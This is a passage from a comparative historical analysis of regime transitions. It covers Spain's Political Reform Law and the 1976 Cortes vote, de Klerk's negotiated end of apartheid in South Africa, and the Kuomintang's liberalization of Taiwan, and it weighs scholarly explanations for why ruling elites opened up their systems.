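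Others share the credit with Fernández-Miranda. *Antecedentes de la Ley para la Reforma Política* (Gutiérrez Carreras, 2017) traces the main ideas to earlier projects and newspaper articles. A minister, Alfonso Osorio, had proposed a similar one-step reform to Arias in April. Three days before Franco died, the Supreme Court had ruled in a case about free expression that the Fundamental Laws could be replaced or repealed by the procedure in Article 10. The judgment was not published, but the cabinet knew of it.

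### Getting it through the Cortes

Suárez explained the plan to the army's senior commanders first, on 8 September. They broadly accepted it and asked for guarantees of Spain's unity. He was deliberately vague about whether the Communists would become legal. Two weeks later his deputy, General Fernando de Santiago, resigned over the direction of the reform, and Suárez replaced him with a more democratic officer, Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado.

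The National Council had to report on the bill next. It asked for ten changes, several of which would have gutted it. The government dropped the preamble, which the council disliked, but ignored nearly everything else the council wanted and sent the bill to the Cortes on 15 October.

Fernández-Miranda, as president of the Cortes, decided how the bill would be debated. He used an urgent procedure and chose five reformers to present it. One of them, Miguel Primo de Rivera, was a nephew of the founder of the Falange, Spain's fascist party. In the spring he had complained that Fraga's reform was sending the National Council "to the gas chamber". Members submitted 83 amendments, but only the 19 with at least ten backers went forward. Members would cast the final vote on the whole text by open roll call, so every opponent would have to say no aloud. Fernández-Miranda also remarked that although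 nobody could dissolve this Cortes, its extended term could be cut short.

The hardliners spoke first. Blas Piñar argued that Article 10 could not be used to change the Fundamental Law on the principles of the Movement, because that law described itself as permanent and unalterable. José María Fernández de la Vega recalled Franco's boast that he had left everything "tied up and well tied". He said, accurately, that the opposition had failed to undo Franco's arrangements, but that insiders were now undoing them despite their oaths.

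The main bargaining was over the electoral system. Fraga had refused to serve under Suárez and, with six other former ministers and notables, had founded a conservative coalition, the Popular Alliance. Osorio counted 183 sympathizers of the coalition among the 531 members of the Cortes. Fraga expected an absolute majority in free elections, especially under a winner-takes-all system that would weaken the left's vote in the cities. His colleague Cruz Martínez Esteruelas announced that he and others would abstain unless the Cortes voted separately on their amendments, and their abstention would have defeated the law.

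The government could not simply give in, because the illegal opposition parties might boycott an election without proportional representation. On the morning of 18 November ministers worked out a compromise. Congress would be elected proportionally, but each province would be a constituency with a minimum number of seats, which favoured small, conservative provinces, and parties would need a minimum share of the vote. Osorio quietly checked through an intermediary that the opposition would accept it. The law needed about 330 votes, two thirds of the 497 members present, and that evening it passed with 425, including that of Arias.

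A referendum followed on 15 December. Because nobody had consulted them on the law, the main opposition parties asked people to abstain. Turnout was 77.4 per cent, and 94.2 per cent of votes were in favour. In the Basque Country only 53.9 per cent voted, an early sign that the new political system would struggle to win over the region.

### Why members voted themselves out

The vote is puzzling because the same Cortes had resisted Arias's mild reform, and Suárez's went much further. On 13 July, in Suárez's second week, the penal code change had passed by only 248 to 174, with 57 abstentions. The same figures in November would have defeated the law. The fullest study of the vote, Sánchez-Cuenca's *Atado y mal atado* (2014), is about this puzzle. Its title changes Franco's boast to "tied up and badly tied". The 2012 paper is a draft of the book's central chapter.

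Ambition probably motivated some members. Dionisio Martín Sanz, an opponent of the reform, drew laughter and loud applause when he told the chamber he was enjoying the argument over electoral systems, since everyone was really working out which one would bring them back. But only 145 of the 531 members stood for election in 1977, many of them for parties nostalgic for the dictatorship that had no hope of winning, and 37 won seats. Others did not need to stay in politics, since a significant share were career civil servants with posts to return to, as Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez point out.

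In the autumn of 1976 most of the regime's elite also expected the right-wing Popular Alliance to dominate the new parliament. This helps to explain why the Alliance's founders came to support the reform, but a member of the Cortes who simply wanted to stay in power should have preferred Arias's plan.

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that most members cared more about avoiding the losing side than about the content of the reform. He takes the idea from Ivan Ermakoff's study of the German and French parliaments that handed power to Hitler in 1933 and Pétain in 1940. When nobody knows what is coming, legislators watch their colleagues, because anyone who guesses wrong risks being isolated. Under Arias there were several bills, no clear leader and a king who had not revealed his position, so members followed the mood of each session. Suárez offered one vote on one short text, with the visible support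 of the king and the generals. Newspapers predicted that it would pass. At a dinner of Francoist notables on 18 September, most guests already thought that it would pass and that fighting it was pointless.

To test this, he compared members' votes in November with their positions on three earlier occasions: the law on associations, the penal code, and a hardline letter of protest. Some 269 had never opposed reform, while about 190 had opposed it at least once and then supported Suárez, including 20 who had opposed it all three times. The figure of 190 is approximate because his table seems to count the 34 absent members as supporters. But at most 269 yes votes came from consistent supporters, about 60 short of two thirds, so the result depended on the members who switched.

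Older and longer-serving members were more likely to withhold support, and being an officer raised the probability by about twenty percentage points. The switchers, however, looked much like the consistent supporters. Sánchez-Cuenca takes this as a sign that they had changed their guesses about other members, not their own beliefs. He admits that the statistics are not conclusive, and his caution is justified because the same pattern would appear if nearly all the waverers had separately decided to obey the king. He counts the king's backing among the things that shaped members' expectations, and the data cannot separate obedience to the king from fear of isolation.

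Ministers also lobbied members individually. Osorio said that only a few refused him, and one official lobbied about sixty. There were rumours of blackmail and of a Caribbean cruise for uncooperative union representatives. The cruise story may be partly true, since ten union representatives were reportedly travelling to a congress in Panama that week, and the union group made up 56 per cent of the absentees but 27 per cent of the chamber. None of this could explain why the bill received nearly a hundred votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

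### The Communists and the election of June 1977

On 9 April 1977, during the Easter holiday, Suárez legalized the Communist Party. Many officers felt that he had deceived them the previous September, and the navy minister resigned. But much of the left would have called the election a sham without the Communists. Their leader, Santiago Carrillo, accepted the monarchy and the flag within days.

Spaniards voted on 15 June. Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, came first but fell short of a majority, and the Socialists came second. The Popular Alliance, which had fought hard over the electoral system, finished behind the Communists. The system rewarded a large party of the right, as the Alliance's founders had expected, but Suárez's party benefited instead of theirs. Of the 54 members of the old Cortes who stood for the Alliance, 10 won seats, and Martínez Esteruelas was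 among those who lost. Suárez's party ran 31 members of the old Cortes, and 27 won.

### Strikes and reform from above

Sánchez-Cuenca shows that real bargaining between reformers in the Spanish regime and moderates in the opposition began only after the election, although people often describe the whole transition as a pact between them. Before the election, Suárez met opposition leaders but refused to negotiate, on the grounds that nobody had voted for them yet. Bargaining began once the election had left the right and left about level, and it produced the amnesty of October 1977, an economic agreement and the 1978 constitution.

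The strikes still mattered because they divided the regime's politicians and made it very hard to avoid change. But they cannot explain why Suárez succeeded where Arias had failed, since strikes and demonstrations stayed at similar, fairly low levels between June and November 1976. The opposition's general strike on 12 November, days before the debate, was the largest since Franco's death but came nowhere near stopping the country.

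Another political scientist, Josep Colomer, gives the opposition a larger role, arguing that Suárez, unlike Arias, could threaten the hardliners with a deal with the opposition if they blocked him. Sánchez-Cuenca finds no trace of such a threat, and it would have been hard to believe, since Suárez insisted on no break with Franco's legality. But the opposition did have some power apart from marches, because an election it boycotted would have been worth little to the king or to Suárez. Osorio's discreet inquiry on the morning of the vote is the best evidence that the government knew this.

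### The coup attempt of 1981

Because Spain reformed through its existing laws, the dictatorship's officers kept their posts. On 23 February 1981, as Congress voted on a successor to Suárez, who had resigned, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard led armed men into the chamber and fired at the ceiling. He had already served a short sentence for a plot in 1978. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. General Alfonso Armada, a former aide of the king, hoped to lead a government of national salvation. Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day.

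The rebels had hoped for the king's approval, and people have argued ever since about whether he encouraged them. He denies it in his memoir, as El HuffPost reports in *La versión del 23-F contada por el rey Juan Carlos*. But he admits that he promoted Armada to deputy chief of the army staff over Suárez's objections, and that he did not take it seriously when he heard that Milans was shouting at a dinner about bringing out the tanks. He also invited Armada to dinner to find out what the troops were thinking, and says that Armada lied to him. He writes that he realized too late that everyone was playing with fire. These admissions of carelessness are more believable than his general assurance that he has nothing to hide.

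That night he used the authority Franco had given him to protect the new democracy. The commanders who obeyed him did so largely because he was their commander-in-chief and Franco's chosen heir, which had also mattered to the Cortes in 1976.

### What Juan Carlos wanted

Treisman's conclusion that Franco's circle had picked a covert reformer fits what Juan Carlos did, but there is little evidence of when and why he decided on reform. He may have said nothing about democracy in December 1975 because he was hiding his plans or because he was undecided. He first clearly committed to democracy in public in June 1976, a month before he changed prime ministers, when he told the United States Congress that the monarchy would let different governments take office according to the people's freely expressed wishes.

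Juan Carlos might have done the same if he had cared only about his throne. His brother-in-law, Constantine II of Greece, had lost his own for good in a referendum in December 1974, after the fall of a dictatorship that he had at first sworn in. The Spanish monarchy owed its restoration to Franco and would have had poor prospects if his regime had collapsed.

The memoir does not settle whether Juan Carlos was a convinced democrat or a careful heir to Franco. He presented it in France as his "legacy to Spain", according to El Español's *Juan Carlos I presenta en Francia sus memorias* (2026), and it is openly an attempt to win back a reputation that scandals had ruined. He writes warmly of Franco, whose intelligence he admired and to whom he says he owed the crown. This is an inconvenient admission, and it suggests that he did not see himself as an enemy of the regime waiting for his chance.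 The story about the bread shows that he had settled on Suárez months before he appointed him. But "reform without rupture" describes how he wanted change to happen, and either a democrat or an heir could have wanted it that way.

The government declassified 153 sets of documents about the coup in early 2026, a few months after the memoir appeared. They concern his conduct in 1981, when he already had a constitution to defend, so they can reveal little about why he opened the regime five years earlier.

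## South Africa: De Klerk and the end of apartheid, 1985–1994

Unlike Spain's reformers, F. W. de Klerk's National Party, which had governed South Africa since 1948, could not hope to win a free election. Its supporters were white, and by 1985 whites made up about 15 per cent of the population. Afrikaners, the people of mainly Dutch descent who ran the party, made up about 8 per cent. Black South Africans made up about 70 per cent, but under apartheid, the party's system of racial separation, they had no vote for the national parliament. The government assigned them to ten ethnic "homelands" and for decades arrested those who came to the cities without a pass. Although an ordinary free election would end the party's rule, De Klerk opened the system, believing he could negotiate a constitution that limited what the winners could do.

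### Pressures on white rule

Hermann Giliomee (1997), in *Surrender Without Defeat*, puts great weight on demographic change. Whites had been a fifth of the population from 1910 to 1960, enough to fill every important post in government and industry. Their share then shrank, and demographers expected it to fall to 11 per cent by 2010. Employers ran short of skilled whites and began to break the rules that reserved jobs for whites. Officials could no longer stop black workers from settling in the cities.

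Economic growth also slowed, from about 5 per cent a year over the previous fifty years to 1.6 per cent a year between 1975 and 1991, about half the rate of population growth. Oil prices and weak demand for the country's exports were partly responsible. So was the government's effort to make white South Africa self-sufficient through high tariffs, plants that made oil from coal, and aid that supplied a fifth of white farmers' income.

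The government's limited reforms left it with better-organized opponents. In 1979 it let black trade unions into the official bargaining system, expecting them to stay out of politics, but they became the best-organized part of the opposition. In 1984 it created separate chambers of parliament for Indians and for Coloured people, the official term for people of mixed ancestry, but offered the black majority nothing comparable. Eighteen of the ruling party's members of parliament had left over this plan in 1982 and founded the Conservative Party, which split the Afrikaners. The plan also united black opponents. From mid-1984 to mid-1986 there were uprisings across the townships, the segregated black districts outside the cities. The government declared a partial state of emergency in 1985 and a national one in 1986, and arrested tens of thousands of activists.

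Foreigners expected President P. W. Botha to announce bold reforms in a speech on 15 August 1985, during the revolt. Instead, according to the Johannesburg newspaper Mail & Guardian, he wagged his finger at a television audience of more than 200 million and warned them not to push South Africa too far. At about the same time, the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its loans, and other banks followed. Two thirds of the country's foreign debt was short-term, so the government could not pay and froze repayments on $14 billion owed to banks. According to Stellenbosch University, several banks refused to deal with South Africa directly, so a former head of the Swiss central bank had to mediate.

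South Africa was also fighting in Angola and in Namibia, which it ruled. In 1988 it agreed to withdraw from both. By 1990 de Klerk was citing Namibia's coming independence as evidence that his government negotiated in good faith.

### What sanctions did

Foreign governments also imposed trade and financial sanctions. Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concluded that their role in ending apartheid was "probably very small" and mainly psychological, although people often credit them with ending it. The sanctions did limited economic damage, and the political change came several years later.

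Coulibaly (2005), in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, found that investment and output were lower during the embargo, from 1985 to 1993, than before or after it. But comparing periods cannot isolate the embargo's effect, because it began in the middle of the township revolt, which would have frightened investors anyway, and the economy had already been slowing for a decade. Giliomee reports that exporters got around the trade sanctions, at a cost, by finding new markets. The loss of bank loans hurt more, but it was only partly a sanction, since banks had their own reasons to worry about lending to a country in revolt.

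Sanctions may have had more influence after 1990, when de Klerk was negotiating and badly wanted foreign governments to lift them.

### The search for a way out under Botha

The government was in no immediate danger. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had been illegal since 1960, and in 1989 it admitted to its members that it could not significantly step up its armed struggle. But the police could not stamp out popular resistance either. Mike Louw, then a senior intelligence officer, later told Giliomee that the government had not lost control anywhere, but that "politically and morally we were losing."

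Botha's ministers did not know what to do about it. At a cabinet committee meeting in March 1986, Botha complained that they wrote speeches for him saying he stood for a unitary South Africa, and asked, "but what do we mean by that?" De Klerk said he could live with a rotating presidency as long as somebody in the government had the power and authority of a P. W. Botha.

The Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society of Afrikaner men whose members included ministers and senior officials, took up the question that year. On 30 and 31 May its chairman, Pieter de Lange, met Thabo Mbeki of the ANC in New York, according to Afrikanerbond's *Honouring memory of Prof Pieter de Lange* (2019). In June the society sent its branches a paper on the conditions for Afrikaner survival. According to *Cyril's eyes lit up*, Moodie's study of the society's archives, the paper stated that Black South Africans had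 to take part in politics at every level and that the head of state need not be white. Under its proposals, the constitution would limit the president's power so that no group could dominate another. The paper also stated, in Giliomee's translation, that "the greatest risk that we are taking today is not taking any risks."

Of the 1,012 branches that replied, 96 per cent approved the paper in principle. By far the most common objection was that neighbourhoods should stay segregated. Early in 1987 about a hundred prominent Afrikaners met to work out the details. They agreed that black people must share in the highest decisions and that a veto for each group would be useful. They also agreed that negotiating with the ANC was impossible, because they believed the Communist Party controlled it.

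Meanwhile, officials were talking in secret with Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader who had been in prison since the early 1960s. He told them that majority rule was not negotiable, but that whites would need guarantees that black domination would not replace white domination. Giliomee says that almost all the party's leaders who dealt with Mandela considered him a "godsend". Botha met him shortly before leaving office. Business executives and Afrikaner intellectuals were also visiting the ANC in exile.

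### De Klerk takes over

Botha had a stroke early in 1989, gave up the party leadership, and resigned as president later that year. His successor, De Klerk, came from a political family and had a reputation as a conservative. According to Giliomee, he had opposed reforming apartheid until 1987. The party's right wing backed him, and the reformers distrusted him.

De Klerk had reasons to move quickly. He disliked that Botha had let a council of politicians and security officials take decisions that belonged to the cabinet, and he wanted a political solution that would put civilians back in charge. His party was losing white voters to both left and right. The party had also told voters that the election of September 1989 would be the last to exclude black people, which gave him five years at most. The Berlin Wall fell two months after he became president.

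On 2 February 1990 de Klerk opened parliament with a speech that surprised almost everyone. In his *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990), he lifted the bans on the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the Communist Party, and the restrictions on 33 other organizations. He promised to free people who were in prison only for belonging to banned groups, though not those convicted of murder, terrorism or arson. He abolished the emergency rules on the media, suspended executions, and announced that he would release Mandela without conditions. Mandela walked free nine days later. De Klerk loosened the state of emergency but did not end it, although The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid* (2020) says he ended it.

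In the speech, de Klerk also explained why he thought lifting the bans was safe. His advisers, some of them from the security services, had told him that the ANC was weaker now that the governments supporting it in Eastern Europe had fallen, and that it seemed to prefer peaceful methods. The police were confident that they could deal with violence without the bans. De Klerk's stated aims included universal franchise, but also "no domination" and the protection of minorities.

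### What he expected

Two months later de Klerk told an audience at the newspaper *Die Burger* that the government had chosen to negotiate before the balance of power turned against it. "The initiative is in our hands," he said. He cited Rhodesia as a warning, where Ian Smith's white government had waited too long and had to accept a settlement.

De Klerk expected to share power indefinitely. His National Party wanted the existing parties to write the constitution over a long period, without first holding an election to decide how much weight each should have. It proposed a rotating presidency and a cabinet in which the main parties would govern together. The Broederbond had suggested a similar system in 1989, in which all decisions would require consensus. *Breeders bounce back*, a press report from that year, pointed out that this "would give the whites a veto". The political scientist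 Arend Lijphart had been telling party politicians for years that they could only share power or lose it, and by then they agreed.

De Klerk also thought the end of the Cold War would help him. He told white voters that without Soviet support, the ANC was no longer a threat and would have to respect private property. As late as May 1993 he said that his party would "have its hands on the tiller for many years to come."

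### The referendum of March 1992

Few whites wanted majority rule. In a 1986 poll, only 3 per cent of Afrikaners accepted a single parliament with one vote per person. The Conservative Party was gaining ground and claimed that de Klerk had no mandate for his reforms.

In March 1992 De Klerk held a referendum asking white voters to endorse the negotiations, and they did so by a wide margin. Piet Cillie, a retired newspaper editor, had proposed to the Broederbond in 1986 that white voters should pass judgement on any new constitution. De Klerk instead held the vote before the parties had agreed on anything important, so those who voted yes could still believe that he would secure a white veto.

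The vote bound de Klerk's own side, because conservatives could no longer say that whites opposed the talks and white voters had no later occasion to reject the result. Giliomee adds that the party's members of parliament trusted him because of his conservative past. Whenever they objected, he told them that the only alternative was a security crackdown, and he could assure most of them that their political careers would continue.

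### How the party lost the bargaining

The main negotiations had begun in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). They stalled in May 1992 because the parties could not agree on how large a majority the final constitution would need. In June, attackers killed dozens of people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC blamed the government, broke off the talks, and began two months of strikes and marches.

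De Klerk did not try to wait out the ANC. According to Giliomee, he feared that a crackdown would ruin his chances of getting the remaining sanctions lifted and that a long stalemate might wreck the economy. In September he and Mandela signed the Record of Understanding, which restarted the talks. De Klerk set no conditions and accepted nearly everything the ANC had asked for, including an elected assembly to write the final constitution. Giliomee thinks he should have held out between July and September to test the ANC's resolve, but admits that its leaders, who had spent decades in prison or poorly paid in exile, might have been prepared to go on like that. De Klerk also had reason to worry about the economy after the crisis of 1985.

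The idea of a group veto was failing at the same time. In 1986 Ignatius Rautenbach, a constitutional lawyer on the Broederbond's committee, had distinguished groups whose members want to belong from groups that exist only because outsiders classify people that way. He warned that any official list of groups would look like apartheid. The party could not demand a veto for whites while claiming to have broken with apartheid, so it presented itself as a non-racial party of shared values. This made the ANC's case easier, because a country without racial parties would need only an ordinary democracy.

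In mid-1992 Francois Venter, a law professor on the same committee, drafted a paper for the government based on the idea of a constitutional state, in which courts protect individual rights. Roelf Meyer, the government's chief negotiator, told Moodie that his ANC counterpart, Cyril Ramaphosa, was delighted with the paper and that the rest was easy. Meyer may be right about the constitutional principles, but the ANC had just walked out of the talks, and the two sides still had to settle who would govern.

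The end of the Cold War hurt de Klerk as much as it helped him, because Western governments no longer needed a reliable anti-communist in Pretoria. At a critical moment, an American official said that minorities had a right to safeguards but "cannot expect a veto". The ANC also dropped nationalization as a main part of its programme, so the National Party could no longer claim that business needed its protection.

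Mandela refused to write lasting power-sharing into the constitution and gave de Klerk only a verbal assurance that he needed him. The interim constitution provided for a Government of National Unity until 1999, in which Mandela would have the final say. When the cabinet met to approve the deal, one minister shouted at de Klerk that he had given South Africa away.

Last-minute concessions also brought the right into the election of April 1994. General Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, had threatened to seize land for an Afrikaner state. He agreed to take part after the negotiators promised a council to study the idea.

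De Klerk had hoped for 30 to 35 per cent of the vote and got 20. The ANC won about 62 per cent of the seats, with more than 80 per cent of the black vote. Inkatha, the Zulu-based party of Mangosuthu Buthelezi, came third. About half the National Party's voters were not white, while Afrikaners divided almost evenly between it and parties further to the right. De Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. In 1996, after failing to get power-sharing into the final constitution, his party left the government.

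### Violence during the talks, and what he knew

Thousands of people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and of Inkatha. The ANC said that a "third force" of soldiers and policemen was arming Inkatha and carrying out attacks itself to weaken the ANC. De Klerk dismissed a small number of officers whom he suspected of involvement. He must have taken the accusation seriously by then, but the dismissals do not show how much he had known earlier or whether he could have stopped such activities.

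In 1996 de Klerk told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, that he had never authorized gross violations of human rights. The commission planned to name him as a perpetrator of abuses but removed the passage after he challenged it in court, according to Human Rights Watch's *South Africa's Last Apartheid President Leaves Behind a Conflicted Legacy* (2021). The removal did not establish that the passage was false. The Wilson Center's *The Passing of F.W. de Klerk* reports the allegation that he knew about the death squads that murdered activists, and says that he "dissembled" when confronted with it.

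Judging by the evidence, De Klerk was in much the same position as Gorbachev after Vilnius. He denied giving orders to kill, but he led a government whose forces had killed people. He needed those forces to stay loyal, and the settlement promised them amnesty.

### Why he did it

Giliomee regards the opening as a reasoned gamble, but he thinks de Klerk then lost the negotiations. In his view, de Klerk relied on persuasion, never made clear that power-sharing was his minimum, and wrongly supposed that the ANC could not govern without his party. Giliomee also argues that under Botha, or under several other possible successors, the party "could and would have dominated the country into the next century". If so, de Klerk had an option that would have kept the regime in power longer, as Treisman's definition of a mistake requires. But Giliomee says that the policies needed to keep the party dominant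 would have been unworkable, and his own figures suggest that staying in power would have become harder every year.

*Forging Democracy from Below* (Wood 2000) argues that South Africa's transition would not have happened when or as it did without the revolt. Wood compares South Africa with El Salvador, where landowners also relied on the state to control their workers. White employers in South Africa had long supported a system that kept black wages down through pass laws and restrictions on unions. Strikes, boycotts and sanctions eventually made this system so expensive that many employers preferred a compromise and pressed the government to negotiate. Wood argues that the government could contain the revolt but not end it, though she does not claim that the rebels could have won. Her account is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites concede democracy for fear of revolution,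 which Treisman finds fits South Africa very well.

The settlement resembles the bargain Wood describes, since the ANC accepted private property and markets in exchange for political power. Her claim that employers pressed the government is less certain. Wood herself says the state had considerable independence from the mostly English-speaking business owners, and Giliomee says ministers paid far more attention to Afrikaner lobbies. Inside the Broederbond, officials and professors reached similar conclusions by arguing about Afrikaner survival, and the revolt could have influenced them directly. Wood's account is stronger for mid-1992, when de Klerk made concessions under pressure from mass strikes, although Giliomee blames the concessions on his temperament.

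De Klerk's explanation was moral. In a video that his foundation released after his death in November 2021, he apologized "without qualification" for the pain apartheid had caused. According to Polity's *FW de Klerk apologises without qualification for apartheid in last message* (2021), he said that his views had changed completely since the early 1980s, "as if I had a conversion", and that this had motivated his reforms. The dates are hard to reconcile with Giliomee's account, in which de Klerk was still resisting reform in 1987. In 2020 he had also refused to call apartheid a crime against humanity.

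De Klerk's speeches in 1990 appealed mainly to white self-interest, but they prove little about his motives, because he was trying to win over white voters. His remarks in January 1997, when the new constitution was complete, are more revealing. He called the decision to give up national sovereignty one of the most painful a leader could face, and said it had meant abandoning "the ideal on which we have been nurtured".

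## Taiwan: a ruling party that opened up and kept winning

The Kuomintang (KMT), Taiwan's ruling party, let an illegal opposition party survive in 1986 and then beat it in free elections for most of the 1990s. De Klerk's party, by contrast, could hope for at most a share of power when he lifted the ban on the ANC. The KMT lost the presidency in 2000 and won it back eight years later. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong use Taiwan's case to argue that some ruling parties give up dictatorship because they are strong enough to do without it.

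### Kuomintang rule

The KMT came to Taiwan from mainland China. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, took over the island in 1945, after fifty years of Japanese rule. In 1947 his troops put down riots there, killing as many as 20,000 people by some estimates. Two years later he lost the civil war to the Communists and fled to Taiwan with more than a million soldiers, officials and followers. The six million Taiwanese often saw them as new colonial rulers.

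The government imposed martial law in 1949 and kept it for 38 years. It banned new parties and tried political opponents in military courts. Because it still claimed to govern all of China, members of parliament elected on the mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats for decades.

In 1950 Chiang Kai-shek put his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, who had spent twelve years in the Soviet Union, in charge of intelligence and security. The repression the son ran became known as the White Terror. Michael Reilly, a former British representative in Taiwan, writes in *Chiang Ching-kuo* (Engelsberg Ideas) that arbitrary arrest and torture were common. Chiang Ching-kuo became premier in 1972 and president in 1978.

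As premier he brought several native Taiwanese into the cabinet, among them Lee Teng-hui, an agricultural economist. Chen Shih-horng, in a book quoted by Taipei Times (2018), dismisses this as a "strategy of pacification" because real power stayed with the mainlanders.

The KMT also allowed elections for local posts. Its opponents could not form a party, so they ran as individuals and called themselves the *tangwai*, or "outside the party". They began to work together in the 1977 local elections. Suspicions of fraud set off a riot in the town of Chungli, where, according to Asia Pacific Forum, protesters burned down a police station and police shot and killed two young men. Tangwai candidates won control of Taoyuan and Kaohsiung counties.

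In December 1979 an opposition rally in Kaohsiung for International Human Rights Day ended in fighting with the police. Reilly says that government provocateurs started the violence, although Chiang had ordered the police not to hit back. A military court sentenced eight of the leaders to between twelve years and life in prison. While one of them, Lin Yi-hsiung, was in custody, someone murdered his mother and two of his daughters. In the summer of 1981 Chen Wen-chen, a statistician visiting from the United States, died after the security police summoned him. Nobody solved either case. According to *Elite Politics in the Process of Taiwan’s Regime Change (1984-1987)* (You 1993), many people blamed the security services.

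The opposition survived the trials. Chen Shui-bian, one of the defence lawyers, and Annette Lu, one of the defendants, became Taiwan's president and vice-president in 2000.

### Henry Liu and the cost of repression

In October 1984 gunmen killed Henry Liu, a Chinese-American writer who had published a critical biography of Chiang Ching-kuo, at his home in California. It soon emerged that Taiwan's head of military intelligence had directed the killing, and he went to prison. Many people suspected one of Chiang's sons as well, though You calls this only a rumour. James Soong, then one of Chiang's close aides, confirms in his memoir, *The Inside Story of Taiwan's Quiet Revolution* (Soong 2022), that the intelligence services had approved the operation. He adds that Chiang then had him sit in on their briefings. Chiang had run these services for fifteen years, but he seems to have felt that he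 no longer knew what they were doing.

Liu was an American citizen, and Congress held hearings on the murder. American law allowed Congress to stop arms sales to governments that harassed people in the United States, and Taiwan depended on American arms. In 1985 a scandal at a Taipei credit cooperative exposed corrupt links between officials and big business. That year Chiang said publicly that no member of his family would succeed him. He had already made Lee Teng-hui his vice-president.

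### The illegal party of September 1986

In May 1984 the tangwai founded an association for "public policy research", which the KMT saw as a party in the making. The law allowed only one registered association for each kind of activity, so the KMT had friendly academics register a public policy association first. That made the tangwai's association illegal, but the government did not close it, and by early 1986 the association was opening branches across the island.

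Four respected intellectuals, one of them an adviser to Chiang, offered to mediate. On 10 May 1986 they gave a dinner at which three KMT officials and the tangwai's leaders argued for five or six hours. The officials asked the tangwai leaders not to measure Taiwan by the standards of Western democracies, and to register their association under another name. The tangwai leaders replied that if they had to register, the KMT should too. The two sides agreed that the branches could stay open while they went on discussing the name.

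You gives several reasons why the KMT was willing to talk. Repression no longer deterred the opposition, since the tangwai had won about 30 per cent of the vote in the 1985 local elections and all eleven of its candidates for Taipei's city council had been elected. The security services, which had led the crackdown after Kaohsiung, could hardly risk more bad publicity after the Liu case.

The talks broke down after a court sentenced three opposition figures for libel. Another libel conviction in September brought large crowds onto the streets of Taipei. On 28 September the tangwai's leaders suddenly announced that they had founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). They expected to go to prison and had made arrangements for it.

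The security services had a list of 140 people to arrest, and the justice minister insisted that new parties were illegal. Chiang met the heads of the party, the government, the army and the security services the next day, but nobody had published an account of these meetings when You wrote. On 30 September Hu Fu, one of the mediators, suggested that the government could announce that the new party was still being formed, so there was nothing yet to act against. The KMT agreed.

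In early October Chiang told Katharine Graham of the *Washington Post* that he would soon end martial law. New parties would have to accept the constitution, oppose communism and have nothing to do with the movement for Taiwanese independence. He also told his party's leaders that "things have changed, environments have changed, and currents have changed too". The DPP replied in friendly terms and avoided the question of independence, which many of its leaders wanted. You hesitates to call this a pact, but it let both sides avoid a fight.

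### How much Chiang gave away

The government ended martial law on 15 July 1987. In January 1988 it ended censorship of the press, and two weeks later Chiang died.

This liberalization was rather safe for the KMT. The old mainland members still dominated parliament, so no election could have removed the party. New laws on national security, demonstrations and associations served many of the same purposes as martial law and banned calls for communism or for dividing the national territory.

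You argues that the opposition forced this on the regime. KMT writers claimed at the time that the party had planned it, citing the twelve senior members Chiang had appointed in March 1986 to study political reform. You notes that the twelve reported in June without proposing anything specific, and approved the end of martial law only after Chiang had announced it. But their list included national security and the law on associations, the two subjects Chiang would have to settle before he could end martial law. He was probably considering an opening before September, and the DPP made him decide sooner than he would have liked.

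His diaries, which run from 1937 to December 1979, the month of the Kaohsiung rally, cannot settle the question. Lin Hsiao-ting, who curates them at Stanford University, told the Taipei Times (2019) that nobody knows why they end there, though Chiang had surgery in 1979. Lin says they show a man far more concerned with developing Taiwan than his father, who mostly wanted to retake the mainland. In January 1970 Chiang wrote that Taiwan's best policy was to develop its economy. When the American ambassador told him in December 1978 that Washington was breaking off relations, he wrote that he was "in agony" but had to calm people down first. At a Hoover Institution event on the diaries, the political scientist Steven Goldstein warned that they record how Chiang saw events and wanted to shape them.

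The best clue to his thinking in 1986 is a remark quoted in the Taipei Times: "If we don't rejuvenate the KMT, people will give up on the party". He sounds worried about the party's decline, which fits both You's account and Slater and Wong's.

### Lee Teng-hui's reforms

Lee Teng-hui became president on the evening of Chiang's death, as the constitution required. After another two weeks of manoeuvring, he also became acting chairman of the KMT. He had no following in the army or the security services, but he was Taiwanese, like most of the voters the party would one day have to face.

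The KMT did badly by its own standards in the elections of December 1989, the first since martial law ended. According to Soong, it won 14 of the 21 posts for mayors and county magistrates and 94 of the 130 newly opened seats in the legislature. He calls this an unprecedented defeat and thought the party should have won them all.

In March 1990, while the old mainland members were preparing to elect Lee to a new term, students occupied a square in central Taipei to demand a new parliament. Lee received their representatives and promised a conference on reform that would include both the KMT and the DPP. The mainland members retired at the end of 1991, and voters chose an entirely new National Assembly, the body that amended the constitution. The KMT won about 70 per cent of the vote. It also won the 1992 election for the full legislature, in which the DPP took around a third of the seats.

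Lee's party still had to decide how to choose the president. Hsu Hsin-liang, a former chairman of the DPP, recalls in *台灣採行雙首長制的爭辯與實踐*, an essay on Taiwan's system of government, that the KMT's planners wanted electors to cast the votes on the people's behalf. In April 1992 the DPP brought tens of thousands of people to the streets around Taipei's main station and kept them there for five nights. Hsu credits these protests with pushing Lee to support a direct election. By other accounts, Lee had changed his mind a month earlier, in a dispute with conservatives in his own party.

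Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in March 1996. China fired missiles into the sea near the island to frighten voters, and Lee won with 54 per cent. The KMT split over the next election, in 2000. Soong, its former secretary-general, ran as an independent after the party chose Lien Chan as its candidate. Soong won 37 per cent and Lien 23 per cent, which let Chen Shui-bian of the DPP win with 39 per cent. Soong and Lien together took about three fifths of the vote, so the KMT lost more because it split than because its support collapsed. It handed over power peacefully.

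### Why a strong party might concede

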